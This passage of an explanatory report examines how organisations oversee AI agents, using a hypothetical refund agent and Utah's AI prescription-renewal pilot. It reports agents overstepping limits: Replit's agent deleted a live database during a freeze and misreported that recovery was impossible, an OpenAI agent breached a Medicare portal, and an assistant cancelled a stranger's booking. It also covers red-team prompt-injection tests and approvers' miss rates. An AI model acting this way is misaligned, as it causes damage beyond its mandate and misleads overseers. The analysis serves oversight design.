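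With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since. The kind of error will probably change less than the rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A developer who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Similarly, a manager who tells the refund agent to "sort out this order" may not have agreed to a payment.

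### Flagged sessions from real use

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was graded 7 or more out of 10, which is about as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

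Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm simply because the work in them is more dangerous.

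The percentages also leave out sessions that the safety systems didn't flag. If the systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 2.6% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would be equally common in both, at about 0.06% of sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates.

The grading is another weak point. The classifier typically errs by inferring consent that the user never gave, and the grading model also had to judge how far the user had consented. If the grading model made the same mistake, it would have classed some of the harmful actions that auto mode allowed as acceptable.

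One bias may run in the opposite direction, because agents in auto mode work for longer between interruptions and so have more chances to do damage in a session. Only assigning the mode at random would separate the approver's effect from these biases.

### Attacks by outside testers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic a set of the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its environment, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%.

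That figure includes attacks Anthropic had seen. Apollo also held back a separate set of attacks. On that set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the old version missed 12% of that set too, the new one missed about 8%, so the improvement was not limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied. Anthropic doesn't report whether the changes also increased false blocks. It warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were designed to find weaknesses.

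A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks switched off, so the models resisted nearly all of the attacks without the approver, and the test can't show how much protection it added. The attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting them.

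For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. Part of that difference may come from the sandbox, which full access removes.

### Independent tests

Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates, mostly on cases chosen to be difficult. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents deliberately vague requests. One request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The agent also tried to delete a colleague's files, and the approver allowed it. Across the tests, Claude Code's approver let through 54% of the actions that went beyond the intended limits, Codex's let through 93%, and Qwen Code's let through 80%.

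For 132 of the 143 such actions, the limit appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, so a careful person might have approved many of them too. The researchers then added one sentence stating the limits and had the approvers judge the same actions again.

| Approver | Out-of-scope actions approved: vague request | Limits stated | Valid actions blocked: vague request | Limits stated |
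|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Claude Code's 67% differs from the earlier 54% because its approver answered differently when asked again about the same 24 actions. Using a stronger model as the approver did not reliably help, but stating the limits did. It helped the agents even more. When they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action. A shop should therefore write down which refunds it allows before it spends money on a better approver.

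Clear limits did not remove every error. In one run, Codex's reviewer rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of them anyway, usually because the damage seemed small or reversible. A refund reviewer that worked the same way might approve any number of unauthorised $15 payments.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks closer to the refund agent's, including bank payments. The researchers offered each approval system actions that a task didn't need and weighted them by harm, counting an irreversible payment 27 times as much as a harmless read. Auto mode allowed 30% of this weighted total, while four other systems allowed 8–13%. A plain list of permitted tools, with no limits on amounts or recipients, would have allowed 36%. But auto mode blocked at most 8 of 316 valid actions, while the other systems blocked 17 to 127. The comparison is rough because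 the researchers could score auto mode only on actions that its agent agreed to attempt.

In testing, auto mode also allowed every action when the instruction for it was in the user's message. That is reasonable for a developer working on their own files, but the refund agent's user is often the customer, who may want a refund the shop doesn't owe. A shop that copied this design would have to tell the approver that only the returns policy and the staff can authorize an action.

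### Harm that the request doesn't show

An approver that reads only text can't judge code it hasn't seen. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to run a second, malicious package before testing, and doubts that any version of auto mode could stop it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar weakness with 102 tasks in which the user asked for a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. Each task had a matching version with the same request but a harmless tool.

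With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% with no approver. The researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, so Anthropic's own version might do better. Their alternative first runs each command in an isolated copy, lists what changed, and has a model judge those changes. Inside Claude Code, this cut the harm rate to 6.9% and blocked only 2% of the harmless twins. Having a model predict the changes instead also reduced harm sharply, but blocked 61.8% of the twins.

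Deleting a copy of the database can't undo a payment, but before any money moves, the shop could calculate what a refund would change, such as the customer's total refunds this month, and give the approver those figures.

### What a person adds behind the approver

Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode's classifier missed, so adding a person behind it would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 (13.6%), raising the catch rate to 90.5%. Testers refused about 5% of the commands the classifier missed and 15% of those it blocked. This difference is unlikely to be chance, so testers and the classifier tend to miss the same commands, perhaps because some dangerous commands look more ordinary than others.

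The overlap explains only part of the small gain. Even if their errors had been independent, these testers would have added only 1.5 percentage points, because they caught so little. A reviewer who caught 60% of the 116 would have brought the total to about 96%.

A person would have to review everything the classifier allows, including all the safe commands, to get even the six extra catches. Reviewing only the blocked actions can't catch anything the classifier missed, and people may approve actions it was right to block. If the testers had been able to overrule auto mode and had made the same decisions, they would have let through 800 of the 937 commands it blocked. People would probably be more careful after a warning, but the return to human approval after three blocks in a row still leaves the decision to people, who did worse than the classifier in the trial.

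Requiring a second model's approval can block valid requests. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models judged 1,215 access requests against written permissions. The best model wrongly approved one request. Requiring a second model to agree removed that error but blocked 171 more valid requests. In another part of the study, a small model asked for a detailed review gave no usable answer to about three-quarters of the requests. The software blocked all of these, so the model seemed strict when it had often failed to reach a decision. A shop that counts blocked refunds should check how many the model actually decided to block.

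### Shared blind spots

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that agents should replace people as reviewers of most code changes, because people tend to approve agent-written code without checking it closely and can't keep up with the volume. The essay acknowledges that a model may miss the kinds of error that its own family of models makes. Its main remedy for missed defects is to require several independent agents, possibly built on different models, to agree.

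Different models may make too many of the same mistakes for one to check another. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared people and four models at spotting synthetic images in legal evidence. The models were mostly right and wrong about the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between models, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between models and people. On that task, a person's review would add more new information than another model's, unlike in the tester trial. The shop faces a similar task when a customer sends a forged photograph of a broken heater, so an employee's time may be better spent on damage claims than on late returns.

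### Responsibility

An automated approver can record a reason for approving a refund, but the shop can't hold it accountable for the decision as it could an employee. It also can't satisfy a rule that requires a person to decide, such as Canada's at Levels III and IV. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person must be legally accountable.

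The reply is that someone who carelessly clicks "approve" can be named as responsible but doesn't really control the agent, which was part of Ben Green's objection to human oversight. The person who sets up the agent can also stay responsible without approving each step. The Gusto engineer in Vorwerck's account, who uses auto mode for less sensitive work, says, "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens." A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people, so that the agent never writes to a colleague on the manager's behalf unchecked.

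### The case for replacing human approval

Most of the published evidence in favour of auto mode comes from Anthropic, which sells the agent and benefits if people let it run for longer. It did pay outside testers and publish unflattering figures, such as the 17% miss rate. The independent results are worse, but they come from tests with vague requests and hidden traps, so they don't measure the miss rate for ordinary work either.

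Which reviewers auto mode is compared with matters as much as who ran the tests. Auto mode did far better than people who approved nearly everything. It might not do better than the reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, who stopped about three-quarters of unsafe requests when the screen explained the requests' effects. Anthropic wrote in March that for someone who carefully checks every action, switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards. When it made auto mode the default in August, it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

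Careful reviewers may be a minority, though. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and for those users any working approver is an improvement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues for human supervision while an agent runs, since developers can't list every possible failure in advance. That is a good reason to check actions before they take effect, but it doesn't show whether a person or a model should check them.

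Splitting refunds between an automated approver and employees would cost the shop less than having employees approve them all. If the automated approver handled 990 of the day's 1,000 refunds, an employee could spend ten minutes on each of the ten largest and finish in under two hours.

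## What limits the damage when review fails?

Employees and automated approvers both let some bad actions through, so an organisation also needs limits that hold whatever the reviewer decides. If the shop's refund tool rejects any amount above $200, the agent can't send $900 through it, even if an employee has clicked "approve" and the agent's reported confidence is 99%. Such limits restrict how much harm the agent's mistakes can do, though they don't make those mistakes less frequent.

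### Seven kinds of limit

IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs for its task, a principle security engineers call least privilege. The table shows how the main limits could work for the refund agent.

| Limit | What enforces it | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The order database, which rejects changes from the agent's account | Leaks of data the agent can read |
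| Credentials for one task | The payment system, which accepts the agent's key only for the current order | A wrong refund on that order |
| Sandbox | The operating system, which blocks outside files and networks | Damage through any connection the shop leaves open, or through a flaw in the sandbox |
| List of allowed tools | The shop's software, which runs no other tools | Misuse of an allowed tool |
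| Spending and rate limits | The payment system, which counts refunds and adds up amounts | Errors that stay below the limits |
| Staged changes | The payment system, which holds each refund for a day | Errors that nobody notices within the day |
| Stop switch | The payment system, once staff cancel the agent's key | Loss of money already sent |

An agent with read-only access can still leak data, so the shop also has to decide what the agent may read. Stability Solutions, one of IMDA's case studies, gave its public-facing agent a separate set of information instead of access to the company's files, so the agent can't reveal trade secrets outside that set. But other AI agents inside the company choose what goes into the set, so the protection depends on how well they choose. Terminal 3's payroll agent has a stricter limit. Secure hardware does the calculations that involve salaries and bank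 details, and the agent sees only reference codes for employees.

Sandboxes suit agents that write and test code, because the work can stay inside until someone has checked it. A refund agent needs a connection to the payment system to pay anyone, and the sandbox doesn't limit what the agent does over that connection.

A stop switch should cancel the agent's credentials, because the agent may not follow a message telling it to stop. Stopping can also leave work half done. For example, the agent may have emailed a customer to promise a refund but not yet submitted it to the payment system, so an employee has to go through the open cases afterwards.

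### Software limits and prompt instructions

The shop could write "never refund more than $200" in the agent's prompt instead of building the cap into its software. If a customer then writes that a manager has already agreed to $900, the model may follow its instruction, or it may treat the message as an exception and request $900. If the cap is in the software, the refund tool returns an error for any amount over $200, whatever the customer wrote.

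A software limit has to cover every route to the same action. If the agent also has a browser logged in to the payment company's website, it can send $900 there, and the cap in the refund tool won't stop it. A cap in the payment system itself would cover both routes. IMDA advises organisations to attempt forbidden actions before launch to check that the restrictions work. For the shop, this would include trying to send $201 by every route the agent has.

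Some rules are hard to write as code. Software can check whether a refund exceeds the price of the order, but not whether a customer is lying about a broken kettle. IMDA accepts that a model may be the best safeguard where fixed rules can't define the risk, and recommends more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable. Prompt instructions are still useful alongside software limits, because an agent that has the refund cap in its prompt can tell the customer straight away that an employee will have to decide.

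### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked and violated an instruction not to proceed without human approval. This reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he then restored it himself.

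Replit's response is better evidence of which limit was missing. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent in development had deleted data from the production database, which "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating the development and production databases "to prevent this categorically", in Masad's words as quoted by Tom's Hardware. It also improved its tools for restoring data and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The agent therefore had write access to live data while working on software under development, and the freeze evidently did not remove that access. Switching the agent's database account to read-only would have made the freeze effective.

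The refund agent's job is to change live records, so separating databases isn't enough to protect the shop. The shop could give the agent an account that can add a refund to an order but can't delete the order. It would also want backups, which saved Lemkin's data.

### The most the refund agent can lose

Suppose the agent has a cap of $200 per refund and a limit of 50 refunds an hour, and the shop takes two hours to notice a fault and stop the agent. The most the shop can lose is

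$200 × 50 × 2 = $20,000.

The loss reaches this maximum only if every refund is wrong and at the cap, which would probably take a deliberate attack or a serious fault. At the usual error rate of 2%, the agent would send about two wrong refunds in those two hours, worth at most $400.

Halving any one of the three numbers halves the maximum loss. To compare the cost of halving each one, we assume that the shop's 1,000 daily refunds arrive evenly around the clock, that 5% are between $100 and $200, and that employees check recent refunds for faults every two hours. Each case or check takes an employee ten minutes, which costs $5.

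| Change | Extra work each day | Extra cost each day |
|---|---|---|
| Cap from $200 to $100 | Employees decide 50 more refunds | $250 |
| Rate from 50 to 25 an hour | Employees decide 400 refunds, because the agent can issue only 600 | $2,000 |
| Detection from two hours to one | Employees make 12 more checks | $60 |

Reducing detection time costs the least here, provided that each check would reveal the fault. Lowering the rate limit costs by far the most, because it blocks ordinary refunds as well as bad ones. A shop that sells mostly cheap goods might do better to lower the cap, which would cost $50 a day if only 1% of its refunds were between $100 and $200.

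However, detection time is the only one of the three numbers that software doesn't enforce. Two hours is an estimate and can be badly wrong. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, only a week afterwards. Scientific American reported that Hugging Face had used its own AI to detect and investigate the attack. If the shop took a week to notice a fault, its maximum loss would be $1.68 million.

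The shop can enforce the two-hour limit by giving the agent a key that expires after two hours unless an employee renews it. But each renewal is another approval, and an employee who renews the key twelve times a day may stop looking at the refunds before renewing it.

A limit on total spending may work better. If the average refund is $50, the agent pays out about $2,100 in a normal hour, far below the $10,000 that the cap and the rate limit allow together. The shop could have the payment system block the agent once it has paid out $4,000 within an hour, until an employee has looked at the refunds. This would limit the loss from a fast attack to $4,000, but a patient fraudster could stay below the limit, so the shop would still need checks for slower losses.

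The maximum loss also depends on how the software counts refunds. If the limit of 50 refunds resets at the start of each clock hour, a two-hour fault that begins at 12:59 can send 50 refunds before 1:00, 50 in the next hour and 50 in the hour after that, for a maximum loss of $30,000. If the shop runs five copies of the agent and each has its own limit, the maximum is five times as high. A single limit in the payment system, counted over any 60 minutes, avoids both problems.

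Holding refunds for a day would reduce the loss more than changing any of these numbers. If the shop noticed the fault within two hours, employees could cancel all 100 refunds before paying any of them. However, every honest customer would also wait a day longer for a refund.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an online service that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

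The agent, an internal OpenAI system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models, was assigned to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it used a weakness in the Medicare portal to retrieve both public and non-public data. It also created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or deleted data. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said the unauthorised access had happened during internal training and evaluation.

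The task required only reading, but the agent's internet access was not strictly read-only. An agent that can write its own requests to a website may be able to change things there if the site is badly protected. A list of approved websites might not have prevented the breach, because a site with Medicare statistics would be an obvious one to approve for research on medical spending. OpenAI could have given the agent stored copies of public pages, or passed its requests through a gateway that only fetched published pages. The portal also let an outsider reach non-public data without an account.

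A second gap was detection. The breach took place on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. If a shop sends fraud alerts to a shared inbox, an alert could similarly go unread over a weekend.

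OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had since added monitoring so that staff could stop training immediately if a model misused the internet, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI imposes new precautions following breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). This should greatly shorten the delay, but staff can stop the model only after the monitoring flags something, and by then the first harmful request may have reached its target.

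### Whose authority the agent uses

If the refund agent logs in with an employee's account, the payment records show that employee's name on every refund the agent issues, and the shop can't lock the agent out without locking out the employee. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, which other systems can verify cryptographically. The organisation should link that identity to a responsible person, department or supervising agent, and record whether the agent is acting independently or for a particular user. It should also keep a central register of all its agents and their permissions, so that staff can find and remove any that are no longer needed.

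IMDA's rule of thumb for permissions is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Suppose the refund agent's own limit is $200. A clerk who may refund up to $100 can use the agent only up to that amount. A manager who may refund up to $500 can use it only up to $200, because the agent's limit still applies.

IMDA also advises that an agent's authority should expire after a set time or session, and that the agent should generally be unable to pass it on. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) does let agents pass authority on, but each one can hand over only part of what it has. If the manager's agent started a second agent to refund one $60 order, the second agent could refund at most $60 on that order. In tests of the core software, the rule held every time and each check took less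 than ten microseconds. Tallam has not yet tested the full design with working agents.

Many existing login systems can't easily apply such rules. According to IMDA, they are typically designed for a single person with fixed permissions, and don't work well for an agent that serves several people or starts other agents.

The rule is also awkward when the user is a customer, who has no authority to issue refunds, so the agent uses the shop's authority at the customer's request. Security researchers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with less authority tricks it into misusing its own authority. The customer's identity can still limit what the agent reads. While the agent is serving one customer, the database should return only that customer's orders, whatever the customer writes.

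Delegation rules work only if the system that receives a request enforces them. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the class. The man had no right to cancel that reservation, so he couldn't have delegated it, but the booking system didn't check.

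### Approving a set of actions in advance

A manager can approve a rule once instead of approving each refund. Armesto and Kolb point out that institutions already delegate authority this way. In their delegation envelope, an agent may act without asking only if the action passes four tests of the request, the evidence, the method and the agent's authority. For the refund agent, the tests might be as follows.

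1. The customer asks for a refund on one item in one order.
2. The order record is current, and the warehouse has scanned the returned item.
3. The money goes back to the original card, after a one-day hold.
4. The refund is no more than $200, and the customer's refunds for the month total no more than $300.

If a refund fails any test, the agent passes it to an employee. The agent can often still do part of the work. In Armesto and Kolb's travel example, it may reserve a fare and draft a message to the employee, but it may not buy the ticket. If it can't get an answer, it releases the reservation.

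Approving 1,000 refunds a day individually, at ten minutes each, would take about 167 hours of work. A manager could spend a week on the four tests and still save time on the first day. But a mistake in the tests affects every refund they cover. If the warehouse scans empty boxes as returned goods, the agent will pay for all of them. The shop can reduce this risk by first running the tests on past refunds and counting how many known bad ones would have passed.

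The tests should also give the same result when only the wording of a claim changes. If "the kettle broke" qualifies for a refund and "the kettle stopped working" doesn't, one of the tests probably relies on a model's reading of the message. Armesto and Kolb propose measuring how much an envelope shifts when claims are reworded.

Terminal 3's payroll limits are a working example, although IMDA's case study does not say how many errors they have stopped.

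### How users remove limits

Users often switch off controls that interrupt them. In Claude Code, they can write rules that let the agent run certain shell commands without asking. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one such rule by June 2026, and that the share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users have a rule allowing any shell command, and another 43% have one allowing any command for an interpreter such as Python. The second kind is nearly as permissive, because a Python script can delete files, send them elsewhere or run other programs. It is unclear whether the percentages refer to all active users or only to those who had written a rule. If they refer to all active users, nearly everyone who had written a rule had written a broad one.

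A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. These figures don't show how many people were working in a disposable sandbox, where switching off the checks can be reasonable.

A rule that allows a command removes the permission prompt for it, but doesn't change what the agent's account can access. If a developer's account has no access to the live database, a blanket rule allowing commands in Claude Code won't grant it. An organisation should therefore put its most important limits in systems that the agent's users can't reconfigure. Adding more permission prompts may backfire. Anthropic reports that at the software company Gusto, tiredness with these prompts was pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks altogether.

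Managers can also weaken limits. Suppose the shop raises the refund cap from $200 to $500 for the December sales and forgets to lower it afterwards. The maximum two-hour loss stays at $50,000 instead of returning to $20,000, and nobody notices because the agent works as before. Temporary exceptions should therefore expire automatically. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, for example, permission to edit files lasts for one session.

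### What developers want before they grant more autonomy

People who switch off prompts may still want limits on the agent. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy. Most developers wanted agents to complete their work reliably, but more than half of the responses also called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

These answers are compatible with the widespread use of blanket permissions, because developers may be rejecting the interruptions rather than control itself. A prompt interrupts a developer every time it appears, whereas a sandbox or a spending cap needs no attention until the agent reaches the limit.

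Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers, who accepted less autonomy for tasks where they were responsible for the outcome. An employee who has to answer for a refund may likewise want a lower cap than a manager who is judged on how fast customers get their money. Both surveys record what developers said they would accept, and people might grant more or less autonomy once they had used an agent with these limits.

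## When can review of every output give way to samples and logs?

An organisation can stop reviewing every output once its reviews show that the agent's error rate is low enough, provided it can tolerate the errors that will then get through. A short run without mistakes is weaker evidence than people tend to expect. After 250 cases in which reviewers found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or almost 9% if the reviewers miss most errors.

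### Four stages of release

Staged release gives an agent more freedom in steps, as evidence about it builds up. The refund agent could go through four stages.

| Stage | What the agent does | What employees check |
|---|---|---|
| Propose only | Drafts refunds | Each draft, as they enter it |
| Review all outputs | Prepares refunds and replies, then waits | Every one, before it goes out |
| Review a sample | Issues refunds alone | A random share, soon after payment |
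| Audit afterwards | Issues refunds alone | The records, at set intervals or after a complaint |

The biggest step is from the second stage to the third, because until then an employee can stop a wrong refund before it is paid. Checking a sample after payment doesn't prevent the errors in it, but the shop learns how often the agent is wrong and can then fix the agent or restrict what it does without approval.

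The shop should set the conditions for each move in advance. Otherwise the decision may fall to employees who are tired of reviewing or a manager who wants to cut costs. Late returns could reach the third stage while damage claims stay in the second. Some organisations can't go past the second stage. Canadian departments with systems at Levels III and IV, for example, must have a person make every decision.

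### How Utah stages prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The system could originally renew 192 drugs, mostly for chronic conditions and none of them controlled substances. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

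1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a service that holds records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed.
3. It asks about the patient's condition, side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests.
4. It either recommends a renewal or escalates the case to a doctor licensed in Utah.

Under the agreement, doctors would review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every renewal after it reached the pharmacy. After that, they would review 5–10% of renewals each month. The agreement named benchmarks, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but set no figures for them.

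The state has since tightened the first condition. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now advances separately, after pharmacies fill 250 prescriptions in that group and the office approves the move. If the groups match the nine classes in the original drug list, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals before the last group advances.

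The second phase is less clear. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to check all of them. If doctors found no errors in 1,000 renewals, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3% with all 1,000 checked and 3% with only 100 checked.

Utah has stricter rules for two newer pilots, in which AI systems treat mild acne and provide physical therapy. At first, two independent doctors must approve every AI-generated prescription. To advance, a system must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases, and must not have missed any case in which it was required to stop.

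### The first five months

Seven months into the partnership, Doctronic was still in the first phase. In May, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the main rates, shown below per 1,000 requests.

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| System recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, where the doctor wanted more information |
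| System escalated the case (280) | 193 | 87, where the doctor thought it overly cautious |

The first doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second doctor reviewed the disagreements, and at least one of the two accepted 97% of all the recommended renewals. The second figure is flattering, because apparently nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had accepted. If Doctronic had to meet the newer pilots' 95% rule, it would pass only on the second figure.

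Slides for the medical board in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* report that doctors agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. This is encouraging, but the doctors judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists facts a pharmacy record may omit, such as recent kidney tests, a new pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. If the patient doesn't mention such a fact either, the doctor and the system can agree and both be wrong.

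The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent evaluation. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements as ranging from no risk to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, and the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

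In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. Such review addresses the concern about patients in the first phase but leaves open whether the system is ready for the second. Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows they are safe.

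The state's best counterargument is that ordinary renewals are often no more careful. According to its memorandum, some doctors approve refills from a queue with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can extend a prescription based on dispensing history alone. But the state also concedes that missing records matter most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats.

### What 250 clean cases prove

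If an agent's error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after *n* cases without an error. For 250 cases, that rate is 1.2%. If the true rate were higher, 250 cases without an error would occur less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good approximation of this limit.

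This ceiling holds only if reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share *r*, it rises to about 3/(*n* × *r*). The last column uses the 13.6% catch rate from the Claude Code trial for *r*.

| Reviewed cases, no errors found | Reviewers catch all errors | Catch 60% | Catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.40% | 1.8% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.17% | 0.73% |

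If its reviewers catch as few errors as those in the last column, the shop would need about 22,000 clean cases to lower the ceiling to 0.1%. It should therefore measure its reviewers' catch rate before relying on their clean record.

Whether a ceiling on the error rate is low enough depends on what an error costs. Full review of 1,000 refunds a day, at $5 each, costs the shop $5,000. An error rate of 1.2% means 12 wrong refunds a day. If each costs $50, even perfect review can save only $600 a day. At the 8.8% ceiling, it could save at most $4,400, still less than the review costs, so the shop can reasonably stop reviewing every refund. But if each error costs $500, 12 errors a day cost $6,000, and full review by careful employees is worth keeping.

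Requiring an error-free run can also pass a less accurate agent or fail a more accurate one. Over 250 cases, an agent with a 1% error rate has an 8% chance of making no errors, while an agent with a 0.1% error rate has a 22% chance of making at least one. If the shop lets the less accurate agent try up to five times without fixing anything, the agent has about a 34% chance of passing.

Utah's rule doesn't require an error-free run. At the published rate of disagreement, the first doctor would question about 23 of 250 recommended renewals. Most of those may not be errors, but if three were, the ceiling on the error rate would be about 3%.

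Counting each drug group separately is an improvement. Suppose only 12 of the first 250 prescriptions had been for blood thinners. Even if all 12 were correct, the error rate for blood thinners could have been as high as 22%, however good the overall record looked.

### Why samples miss rare, severe errors

Random samples are good at measuring common errors. If the refund agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, a careful employee who checks 100 refunds a day will find about two errors a day, and will soon notice if that number rises to ten.

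Suppose the agent also sends one refund in 10,000 to a thief's bank account. At 1,000 refunds a day, this happens every ten days. A 10% sample will include one of these payments about every 100 days. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of those sampled, the shop will catch one about every two years, and the agent will make more than 70 of them in that time.

The shop can do better by choosing which cases to review according to the harm an error would do. It could keep full review for bank account changes and the largest refunds, and sample only the rest. Doctronic's plan includes a quarterly analysis of all escalated cases, but the system had already flagged a problem in those. The most dangerous errors are probably among the renewals where its confidence was high.

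For some blood thinners, Utah's policy office proposed checks that don't depend on a sample. The system would ask about bleeding before every refill and escalate if the patient reported any. The patient would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days, with later reviews twice a year.

Harm can also appear after the review. A doctor who checks a 90-day renewal the next morning can't know how the patient will be in two months, so reviewers should also follow up with some of the sampled patients later. The office also acknowledges that nobody knows how the people who choose to use the pilot differ from other patients. A good record with early users may therefore not hold for later ones.

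### When to return to full review

In the newer Utah pilots, doctors go back to reviewing everything after a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach, and the company must tell the state within 24 hours. Doctronic's three-phase plan describes only moves toward less review, although the state can end the agreement at any time.

Smaller problems need a numerical trigger. If employees check 100 refunds a day and normally find two errors, the shop could return to full review on any day they find six or more. While the error rate stayed at 2%, this would happen by chance about once every 65 days. If the rate jumped to 10%, the rule would have a 94% chance of triggering on the first day. But if the reviewers caught only 13.6% of errors, they would find one or two errors a day even after the jump, and the rule would almost never trigger.

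A change to the agent should also restart the count, because the earlier cases are evidence about the earlier version. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors found many escalations too cautious. The tuned system would have to distinguish the 87 overly cautious escalations in every 1,000 requests from the 193 correct ones. The earlier version's approval record can't show whether the tuned system can do this, because the earlier version escalated both kinds of cases.

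In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, warns of "scope creep", according to TechTarget. This happens when a company makes large changes to an accepted system without the scrutiny the system first faced.

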